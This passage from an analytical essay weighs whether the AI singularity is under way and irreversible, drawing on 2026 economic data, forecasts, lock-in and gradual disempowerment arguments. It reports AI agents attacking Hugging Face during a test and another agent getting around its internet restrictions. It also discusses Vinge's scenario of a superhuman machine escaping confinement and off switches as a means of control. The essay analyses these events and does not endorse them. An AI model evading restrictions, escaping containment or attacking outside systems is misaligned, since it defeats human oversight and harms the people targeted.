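*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports Census Bureau figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If adoption continued along an S-curve towards 100 per cent, half of all firms would use AI in a little over three years and nine tenths in about nine. This is much faster than electrification but much slower than AI's progress on benchmarks. The figures count small and large firms equally, so they understate how many people work at firms that use AI, and they don't show how much any firm uses it.

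Large companies have gone further. In a McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. However, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. These are executives' own estimates, and a company may spend its early gains on making the change.

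Software is the best place to look for larger effects, because AI is unusually good at programming and developers have adopted it eagerly. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liu Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

The bottleneck formula can reproduce this gap. A rise of 180 per cent means that developers produce code 2.8 times as fast. If writing code was 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and the rest stayed as slow as before, then

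$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.3$$

which is the observed rise in releases. On the same assumptions, even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent. The true share is unknown, and more lines of code are not always more useful work, so this shows only that a bottleneck of ordinary size would be enough to explain the result. The flat downloads suggest another one, since people have limited time to try new software.

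AI's effects on jobs are small overall but visible among young workers. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Two years after ChatGPT's release, users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, but the records showed no effect on earnings or hours. The data ruled out an average effect above about 1 per cent. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, a gap they had put at 13 per cent a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

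AI may not have caused the whole gap among young workers. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would hurt beginning programmers whether or not AI could do their work. The gap's growth is harder to explain this way because interest rates stopped rising in 2023.

### What small effects can show

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect figures like these, because companies take years to reorganise, but someone who expects explosive growth could also have predicted them. If people still have to do a fifth of every job, output can't rise more than fivefold, and it will rise far less while most firms use AI for only a few tasks. If AI fully took over 2 per cent of the work, the economy would produce about 2 per cent more. Over three years, that would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal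 business-cycle fluctuations.

Suppose AI takes over another tenth of all work every year and performs that work instantaneously. Output reaches 1.1 times its original level after one year, twice its original level after five and ten times after nine. In the tenth year, when the last of the work is automated, the limit on output disappears. Annual growth rises from 11 per cent in the first year to 100 per cent in the ninth, even though the pace of automation never changes. Anyone who judged the process by its first year would badly underestimate it. But if the last fifth of the work proved impossible to automate, output would follow exactly the same path for eight years and then stop rising.

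There was once a similar argument about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up about eight years later, which supported those who had told the sceptics to wait, but growth slowed again after another decade. So a late rise in productivity growth wouldn't by itself show that an explosion had begun.

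Companies that have already adopted AI could provide useful evidence about what happens to the slow part of the work. A software company, for example, could record how many hours each release spends in design, coding, review and testing. If only the coding hours fall from one generation of models to the next, the company is approaching a limit on how much AI can speed up its releases, and other companies will reach the same limit as they adopt AI. If the other hours also start to fall, the limit is rising, though national statistics would be slow to reflect it.

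## Whether the change would be irreversible

A transformation that spread slowly, one industry at a time, could still be permanent. Kurzweil writes that the singularity will transform human life "irreversibly", which can mean that nobody could undo the change afterwards, that nobody could steer or stop it while it was happening, or that nobody could foresee what it would bring. Singularity forecasts tend not to distinguish these claims, although each can be true without the others.

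### Undoing, steering and foreseeing

Nobody can stop a hurricane, but forecasters see it coming days ahead and people rebuild afterwards. In the 1930s nobody foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, but governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the layer is slowly recovering. A mining company that removes the top of a mountain knows what the result will be and can stop at any time, but it can't put the mountain back.

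People can't give up farming or industry now without causing mass death. Hunting and gathering supported perhaps 10 million people at most and could not feed the eight billion alive today. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in *How a Century of Ammonia Synthesis Changed the World* (2008) that synthetic fertiliser, which is made industrially, fed nearly half of humanity.

Although society couldn't reverse the two earlier transformations, people continued to shape them. Britain restricted children's factory work in 1833, and by 2021 every country had stopped selling leaded petrol for cars. If "irreversible" means only that society couldn't return to its earlier state, the singularity would resemble those two transformations. It would be new if it also took away people's power to decide what happened next.

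### Whether competition makes it unstoppable

Vinge argues that competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He expects that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and lived in deadly fear of it, because stopping would give rivals the advantage.

But if governments were that afraid of the machine, building it first would not be much of a prize. Suppose two rival states consider building one. Being first is worth 10 to the winner and costs the other state 10. The machine also brings a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each state 100. If both race, neither gets an advantage and haste raises the risk to 25 per cent. With these invented numbers, the expected results for one state are:

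| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| This state stops | 0 | −30 |
| This state continues | −10 | −25 |

This state does better by doing whatever its rival does. Both may therefore race towards something they fear, as Vinge expects, but two states that had both stopped would have no reason to start again as long as each could see what the other was doing. If the risk of disaster from one machine were only 5 per cent, a state that continued alone would gain 5, and an agreement would need penalties as well as inspections. Vinge's conclusion therefore fits mildly worried governments better than the terrified ones he describes.

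Attempts to restrain dangerous technologies have a mixed record. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. But the Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Large AI data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories because they use as much electricity as a city, although better algorithms could make smaller ones sufficient. Restraint would also cost more with AI than with nuclear weapons, because AI earns money for its owners and nuclear weapons do not.

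Vinge also doubts that people could build a superhuman machine and keep it confined. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards and has only a limited data link to them. One hour for the guards would give the prisoner 114 years to plan. The guards couldn't outthink the prisoner, but thinking time alone doesn't create a way out. The danger comes from any useful information or designs the guards accept from it. Vinge adds that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would also make it less able, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

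He still thinks people could influence the singularity at the start, though not prevent it. He calls us "the initiators" and says we are free to set the initial conditions, as a small push can start a large avalanche, even if the right push is hard to identify.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who popularised the term "virtual reality", denies in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that technology is an autonomous process that creates itself. He argues that people have to believe in human agency if they want an economy in which they can shape their own lives. Speaking to Knowledge at Wharton, he compared people who want to oversee the singularity with those who once expected to oversee a Marxist revolution. He said that they imagine they will be in control, but will probably just hurt a lot of people. He prefers gradual improvements, such as the American West's move from free land and railway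 monopolies to a more ordinary economy under the law.

Lanier is right that people make every decision along the way, but Vinge could agree and still expect the change to be irreversible. Every driver in a traffic jam chose to drive, and none of them can clear the road alone. Lanier describes a similar problem when he says that digital networks lock their users in and that markets are slow to correct this. He calls the transition to a fairer system by far the hardest part of his proposal. Lanier shows that the outcome depends on human choices, but people would have to make those choices together.

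Marcus argues in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that people can still switch AI systems off, and that greed is the main reason they don't. He applies this to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A person at OpenAI had started the test that led to the attack, and Marcus argues that a physical firewall or the company's ordinary safeguards would have prevented it.

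That is a good reason to doubt that AI is already uncontrollable. But an off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and according to OpenAI's technical report, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Marcus's remark about greed also supports part of Vinge's argument, since the pursuit of profit is one of the pressures Vinge has in mind. And switching AI off will become more disruptive as hospitals, banks and power grids come to rely on it. Marcus accepts that a later superintelligence could be out of our control unless safety research improves radically.

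### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

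These pauses show that companies can interrupt the process for weeks, even when AI already does much of the research. They are much weaker evidence that a long stop is possible. The August pauses covered only part of the companies' work, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run.

A short pause also sets a company back only slightly. At the rate METR's time horizons have grown since 2023, a company that made no progress for two weeks would fall about 8 per cent behind a rival that continued, while one that stopped for a year would be behind by a factor of seven. Only the year-long pause would seriously test whether a company could resist competition. In February, Semafor reported, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause without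 a significant lead over its competitors.

Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, reports that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly and for strong international agreements, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported him. People in the situation in the table above, who would stop if their rivals did, would act this way. But leaders can publicly support a slowdown without slowing down themselves, and President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". No group of leading companies or states has yet stopped for long enough to test Vinge's claim.

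How long people can still stop depends on the role AI plays in the research. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In "weak recursion", a technology is an important input to better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and builds its successor on its own. As far as he knows, this has never happened, and even people don't design better brains for their children.

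Ball thinks METR's study of Anthropic is good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specify these tasks, following goals set by managers. He also points out that AI research needs so much computing power that its speed depends on how much money the builders can raise. In weak recursion, people could therefore still stop the process by withdrawing the money or the instructions.

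Ball wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Companies also use AI to watch for misbehaving agents and to study how models work, so a ban could make AI less safe. But weak recursion can turn into strong recursion without any clear boundary. A manager who approves a thousand machine-written research plans a day is in charge only in name. Ball says that control has to be real, but he offers no way to measure it. Possible measures include how often people reject or substantially change the machines' plans, and whether a company's researchers could continue for a month without their newest model.

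Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. This claim is about the speed of research, which could double while humans still closely direct it. Humans could also lose control of research that is moving quite slowly.

### The black-hole comparison

In physics, a singularity is a place where gravity is so strong that the equations describing space and time break down. A black hole has one at its centre, surrounded by an event horizon, a boundary beyond which not even light can escape. Telling the Future notes that Vinge may not have intended a strict analogy, but others have taken the analogy further. Altman wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

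Comparing the technological singularity to a black hole makes it easy to confuse three meanings of "irreversible", because a black hole has all three properties. Nobody who crosses the horizon can come back, nobody inside can avoid falling towards the centre, and nobody outside can see in. Gravity causes all three, but society has no single force that would have the same effect, so each claim about social change needs its own evidence.

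Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, draws a different lesson from black holes. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he told Business Insider that someone falling into one would glide over the event horizon and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, while everything still seemed the same as before. This is true of a large enough black hole, where the pull at the horizon is gentle and no experiment inside a falling spaceship would reveal the crossing.

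If Bostrom's comparison is a good one, daily life still feeling normal isn't evidence either way about whether we can turn back. The technology executive Robert Szczerba, whom The Week also quotes, sees no sign that AI has passed a point of no return. Unlike an astronaut, a society can also try to turn back. A company that switches off its models for a few weeks learns something about whether it can still turn back.

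Altman's use of "event horizon" is harder to defend. Fortune (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's singularity, an unmistakable break after which progress becomes impossible to predict, with Altman's, which begins while people remain in control. If people are still in control, they can still stop, so in that sense they have not crossed an event horizon. Altman may mean that he doesn't expect anyone to stop.

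The AI researcher Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, compares society to a spaceship just outside a black hole's horizon, which could escape in principle but whose engines are too weak. He thought a singularity might already be practically unavoidable in this way, because political resistance to technology and market forces is "very difficult (but not impossible)", as the slow progress on climate change shows. This is a better comparison because it makes escape depend on effort. But the ship's engine power is fixed, while a serious accident might make governments much more willing to act.

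### How an explosion would look from inside and outside

Hutter also imagines an intelligence explosion with a society of software minds, whom he calls insiders, and ordinary humans watching as outsiders. The outsiders' experience depends on whether the explosion is directed inwards or outwards.

In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers. Outsiders can at first record what the insiders do and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further behind. Eventually they can measure only rough properties such as heat. The insiders' messages may look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information has no patterns left. Hutter doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

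In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more matter into computers and compete with the outsiders for resources. The outsiders probably have to flee, but eventually the computers expand too fast for anyone to escape.

The insiders might not notice an explosion either. If their minds and their virtual world speed up together, life feels the same to them, and the outside world seems to slow down. In Solomonoff's example, each doubling of speed takes the machines two years of their own time, so they would experience infinitely many years of work while four years pass outside.

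This reverses what happens at a black hole, where a falling astronaut reaches the centre in a finite time by her own clock, while an outside observer sees her slow down and never cross the horizon. If the extra computing power instead goes into creating more minds of the same ability, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society as a whole might. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion could happen without anyone observing it.

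These cases are deliberately simple and assume that software can fully simulate minds. But they separate losing understanding from losing control. The outsiders fail to understand the insiders in both cases, but they lose their land and energy only in the outward explosion. In the inward one, they could in principle still cut the power. They would have to do so soon, because two weeks outside would give insiders running at a thousand times human speed about 38 years to prepare.

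### Whether unpredictability defeats the forecast

The claim that nobody can foresee anything beyond the singularity conflicts with the claim that the singularity is irreversible, because calling it irreversible is a prediction about what comes afterwards. If superhuman minds are completely unpredictable, forecasters can't rule out that those minds would restore the old way of life or give people the means to do so.

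Hutter avoids the problem because he expects some general features of a society of software minds to be predictable. He argues that, whatever goals the minds start with, those that try to acquire computing resources will tend to spread and the others will die out. Such a society would spend much of its effort competing for resources. He acknowledges that it could be quite different and more peaceful under a single mind or a strong world government, so even this general forecast depends on how the society is organised.

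Irreversibility is easier to combine with a more limited claim about unpredictability. A person playing a chess champion can expect to lose without being able to predict the champion's moves. Similarly, people may be unable to predict how a superhuman machine would stop them from regaining control but still expect it to succeed. This assumes that the machine would oppose them. A machine that was far more intelligent than us and willing to give control back would make the change easier to reverse. The forecaster therefore has to predict the machines' goals, which Vinge thought were among the most uncertain things.

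### Lock-in by machine-run institutions

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a more serious case for irreversibility, which doesn't depend on a sudden intelligence explosion or unpredictable minds. They argue that machines with general human abilities would make it possible to preserve a set of values, and an institution that carries them out, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They call this lock-in, a state of society that its members can no longer change.

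In the past, institutions have changed because leaders died, successors disagreed with them, officials disobeyed and rivals invaded. Machine-run institutions could avoid most of this. Software doesn't age, and an institution could test each copy of its officials before giving it any power. When an unexpected question came up, the institution could start a stored copy of an original official and ask what the founders would have wanted. If the institution also had overwhelming military and economic power, no rival could overthrow it.

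Digital records can last so long because machines can correct errors. Suppose an institution keeps 11 copies of its values, each with a 1 per cent chance of being damaged in a given year. Every year it compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. It loses the values only if at least six copies fail in the same way in the same year, so the yearly chance of loss is at most

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{11-k} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{-10}$$

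That is about once in 2.3 billion years. With three copies, it would be about once in 3,400 years.

The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If a fault in the repair software had a one in 10,000 chance each year of damaging all of them at once, the values would last about 10,000 years on average, however many copies there were. Stored words can also change in meaning, as parts of the US constitution have in the courts. Finnveden and his co-authors would answer that the institution could also consult the original minds. But this works only if its builders can give machines reliable goals, which the incidents of 2026 suggest they can't yet do. Failure wouldn't rule out lock-in, though, because machines with unintended goals could preserve those goals by the same methods.

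The feasibility of lock-in also does not make it likely. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its yearly risk of collapse below about one in 1.4 million. It could hardly do that while it had strong rivals, so lock-in requires one power to dominate the world or several to reach a lasting agreement. Vinge thinks competition will make the singularity unstoppable, but while that competition lasts, it would also make any particular outcome hard to lock in. The institution's founders could also decide to preserve a process for changing the rules instead of a fixed set of values.

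### Gradual loss of human influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to a permanent order in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that requires no plan or machine rebellion. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines could fill all these roles more cheaply, those in charge would have less reason to respond to what ordinary people want.

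Each step towards automation could look sensible at the time. A company that kept its human managers might lose business to one that replaced them, and a government that refused to automate its army might fear a neighbour that had automated its own. The effects would also reinforce one another, since companies that grew rich from machine labour could pay for political campaigns and for the media that shape public opinion. By the time most people objected, they might have little bargaining power left.

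The process could have no obvious turning point. Suppose production that needs no people makes up 2 per cent of the economy and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 2 per cent. Its share is only 9 per cent after ten years, but it reaches half after 24 years and 90 per cent after about 37.

One objection is that people can have influence without being economically useful. Pensioners no longer work, but politicians listen closely to them because they vote, and in a machine economy people could also own the machines. A reply based on Kulveit and his co-authors' argument is that votes and property rights are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them, and so far those institutions have depended on people who work. More than four fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. Governments funded by oil instead are often less answerable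 to their citizens, although Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of pressure from taxpayers if people build them first.

Another objection is that AI could also strengthen ordinary people. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser as capable as any government's, people could notice early that they were losing influence and organise against it. This would help, but a loyal adviser might also tell each company to automate before its competitors. The advisers would have to help people reach and enforce agreements, which is the same problem that Vinge's argument raises.

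A slow process also leaves more time to correct it, so the claim of irreversibility is the weakest part of the argument. In the example above, production that needs people remains the larger part of the economy for over two decades. During that time, voters could tax machine labour, share out its ownership or require human approval for important decisions. The loss would become permanent only if people missed these opportunities and then lost the means to create new ones.

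Those means include the ability to refuse to obey. Even dictators need soldiers and police who will follow orders, and some governments have fallen when they would not, as the Shah's did in Iran in 1979. A government whose army, police and power stations were all run by obedient machines would no longer face that danger. Even if people had good reasons to accept such a loss of control, they would find it much harder to reverse the decision afterwards.

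## Missed dates, shifting definitions and religious parallels

Nobody can test whether the singularity would be permanent until it happens, but forecasters have also predicted when it will happen. Some of their dates have passed, most recently von Foerster's in November 2026.

### The record so far

The table lists well-known predictions of human-level or superhuman machines, including one by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research. It also gives the age each forecaster reaches, or would have reached, in the year he predicted.

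| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Age | Record in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon (1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | 69 | Failed |
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | 84 | Failed |
| Moravec (1988) | Supercomputers powerful enough for human-level AI | 2010 | 62 | The power arrived, the AI did not |
| Vinge (1993) | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | 86 | Open |
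| Moravec (1998) | Human-level AI | 2040 | 92 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI | 2029 | 81 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | The singularity | 2045 | 97 | Open |

In his first prediction, Moravec estimated that matching a brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second. A Japanese supercomputer passed that speed in 2002, eight years earlier than he predicted. His extrapolation of computing speed was right, but no human-level AI followed, so he was wrong to assume that intelligence would come with the hardware. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, but he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030, which is still four years away.

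Kurzweil's main dates have not yet passed, but he made many smaller predictions for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the same set, and they found only about two fifths true or mostly true. A later group judged about a quarter of his 2019 predictions true or mostly true. Many of the 2019 predictions came true a few years late, so his errors are mostly about timing, which is a serious weakness because his main claim is a date.

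### Twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), by Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and predictions that had already failed were similar to those whose dates had not yet passed.

If forecasters were tracking a real approaching event, the gap between the date of a forecast and the date it predicts should shrink as the event gets closer. A gap that stays near twenty years suggests that they were choosing dates close enough to interest people but too far off to be proven wrong soon.

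Armstrong and Sotala also tested Kelly's 2007 suggestion that people who look forward to a technology predict it will arrive just within their own lifetimes. Kelly got the idea from Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, who had noticed that her colleagues' predicted dates for uploading their minds fell near their seventieth birthdays. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found that the dates did not cluster just before the forecasters' expected deaths. This fits their other result, because if people of any age say "twenty years", a young forecaster's date falls long before death and an old one's may fall after it.

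Their sample is also biased, because someone who expects human-level AI in three hundred years, or never, has little reason to publish a date. The study therefore describes people who volunteer predictions and can't show what AI researchers in general believed.

The newest forecasts break the pattern by looking only a year ahead, so the forecasters will have to answer for them if they are wrong. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. The project moved its forecast five months closer after METR's study of Anthropic.

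### Announcements that it has begun

Since 2025, several technology executives have claimed that the singularity is already under way instead of predicting a date for it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman claimed that humanity had passed the event horizon but admitted that robots did not yet walk the streets and people still died of disease. He found the situation "much less weird than it seems like it should be". TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* suggests that the essay could be an attempt to explain why human-level AI had not yet arrived, and quotes its redefinition of the singularity as something that "happens bit by bit".

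Musk wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity stood in its "foothills". Altman declared in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) notes that this was days after OpenAI had revealed its models' attack on Hugging Face. That month, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* reports, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave OpenAI only an 11 per cent chance of announcing artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. The traders therefore doubted that OpenAI would soon claim human-level AI, which is supposed to come before the singularity that its head had already declared.

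The founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, although they admitted that the term was vague. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) gives the figures behind the claim. The number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, and new sign-ups rose by 50 per cent. The typical new customer of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than new customers had at the same stage a year earlier.

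Those are large changes, but new businesses have multiplied before without a singularity. Applications to start a business in the United States rose by more than half between 2019 and 2021, largely because of the pandemic. Stripe's customers are also not typical. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* notes that 88 per cent of the companies on a Forbes list of leading AI firms use its products. National figures support a narrower claim, as Kahn cites an analysis of Census data in which one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025 while larger ones formed at roughly the same rate as before.

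Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most considered announcement, in a lecture at the October meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes him as saying that this year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He cited AI's progress in mathematics, physics and biology, and he expects better AI to speed up discoveries that make still better AI possible.

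According to Kahn, Clark uses "singularity" to mean the moment when AI pushes science to a pace that people struggle to follow. Mathematics fits this description best. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 unsolved problems, and mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. But human mathematicians already publish more than 100,000 papers a year, and nobody reads more than a small fraction of them. Clark's definition therefore needs a test of keeping up that people passed before AI and fail now.

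Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes Clark's singularity differently, as AI development outpacing human control. *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, from the Polish broadcaster TVN24, reports that he said in the same lecture that people still control the technology. That is compatible with a singularity defined by the speed of science, but if the
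singularity is defined by a loss of human control, it hasn't begun by Clark's own account.

### Checking the claims against older definitions

Marcus complains that none of these executives has defined the term, and he checks their claims against other people's definitions. People can still switch the machines off, as he argued about the Hugging Face attack. They haven't merged with computers, which is how a *Time* interview summarised Kurzweil's idea. Marcus also doesn't think the future has become impossible to foresee, and current AI falls far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

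For this last point he uses ten tasks from a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. They include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing a prizewinning book and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. By Marcus's count, AI could do at most two of the ten.

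He made that count before OpenAI released its papers, many of which came with computer-checked proofs, so he may have to raise it, though checking a model's own proofs is easier than being able to translate any proof a mathematician has written. He is also his own judge, and people will disagree about what deserves a prize. But a machine with the abilities Good described would easily do all ten tasks, however those disagreements are settled.

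Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He mentions that companies boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people, and that the age of abundance Musk promises has not arrived. Vinge's and Good's definitions require neither mass lay-offs nor abundance. The rehiring shows that managers overestimated the AI they had bought, which is a good reason to distrust their announcements but is little evidence about the fastest systems.

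Eden (2016) offers a more systematic test in *The Singularity Controversy*. He found that careful accounts of the singularity share three features: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, meaning a turning point after which we can't understand or foresee events. Of these, acceleration has the best evidence in 2026. Superintelligence exists at most in particular fields, and the singularity Altman describes has no discontinuity because it arrives gradually.

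The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects machines to surpass humans, but thinks that on a cosmic scale the change will matter no more than earlier steps in evolution. Eden presents Chaisson's theory as a powerful argument against the singularity. By this standard, the essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes something that should not be called a singularity.

### What would count against it

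Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observes that if the transformation begins while life still seems normal, each new ability can serve as another sign of it. Setbacks do little to refute the claim that it has begun. A year of slow progress could be a temporary plateau early in the transformation, and unchanged daily life is what a gentle singularity would look like. Brian Jackson, an analyst he interviewed, does name a condition that has not been met. The AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them.

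Clark has made a more testable forecast elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that he puts the odds of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involved at 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

If nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2028, Clark will not be refuted outright, because he gave that outcome a 40 per cent chance. But his forecast can be compared with that of a sceptic who gave the event a 10 per cent chance. The sceptic's probability for the actual outcome will have been 2.25 times Clark's if the event does not happen (90 per cent against 40), while Clark's will have been six times the sceptic's if it does (60 per cent against 10).

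His two figures also make it possible to catch a forecast that slides. Suppose 2027 ends without such a system. Of the 70 per cent of cases in which this happens, 30 have the event in 2028, so the consistent estimate for that year is

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30} \approx 43\%$$

If Clark moved his 60 per cent forecast to the end of 2029, he would need to give a reason for the delay. He would also need to define "no human involved" in advance, since someone would still be paying for the computers, and let outsiders check whether the definition had been met.

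The economic figure in his lecture is harder to test. Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme case in which US output rises from $30.8 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is roughly 9.4 per cent growth a year, about what China managed for three decades and less than half of Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity. If the $44 trillion includes inflation, the scenario is milder, because ordinary growth and inflation totalling 5 per cent a year would take output past $37 trillion. Report quotes Clark as making the forecast conditional on AI continuing to improve, so a shortfall could always be attributed to AI not having improved enough.

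Kurzweil accepted a stricter test in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under the rules, three judges each question the computer and three people for two hours each. If no computer passes by the deadline, Kurzweil will lose the bet and will have missed one of his two main dates, though a pass would not prove that the singularity was near.

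### Religious expectation

The philosopher John Gray wrote in *The New York Review of Books* in 2011 that the singularity resembles apocalyptic myths, in which a world-changing event is about to interrupt history. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a better one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same dissatisfaction with the body in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, along with a coming world of machine intelligence and minds that escape death by moving into software.

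In *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compares the hope of surviving death as software with resurrection. Believers in either have to explain why the being that wakes up would be the person who died and not a copy. Kurzweil's hope extends to his late father, whose papers he has kept in boxes so that a computer might one day re-create him.

The religious parallel fits some versions of the singularity much better than others. Good's argument about machine designers does not involve eternal life, and Kurzweil says he came to his forecast by trying to time his inventions. More important, a comforting belief can still be true. People told myths about flying long before the Wright brothers, and those myths were not evidence that the brothers would fail. Eden complains that dismissing the singularity as religious makes the whole debate look illegitimate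 and so keeps people from examining the arguments.

Religious history is more useful as a guide to what people do when a date fails. William Miller, an American preacher, led thousands to expect Christ's return on 22 October 1844. Nothing visible happened, and some followers concluded that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven. An invisible beginning protects a prophecy in the same way as a singularity that has started without much changing. The executives of 2026 differ from Miller's followers in one respect, since they announced the event early, with Kurzweil's date still nineteen years away, and were not rescuing a prediction of their own. (Musk is a partial exception: according to Marcus, he had promised human-level AI by 2025.)

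In *Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that believers lack a rigorous argument for their position and so hold it on faith. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Answering it requires better arguments and evidence, some of which has appeared since.

### Who benefits

The philosopher Daniel Dennett told *The Guardian* in 2017 that talk of the singularity was preposterous and distracted people from more pressing problems, such as giving AI tools more authority than they deserve. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the race to build general AI to a family of movements, including singularitarianism, that they say inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, promises of utopia excuse harm to people now, including badly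 paid data workers and victims of biased systems. Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and journalist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that such visions appeal to technology billionaires because they reduce every problem to one technology can solve and make endless growth look like a moral duty.

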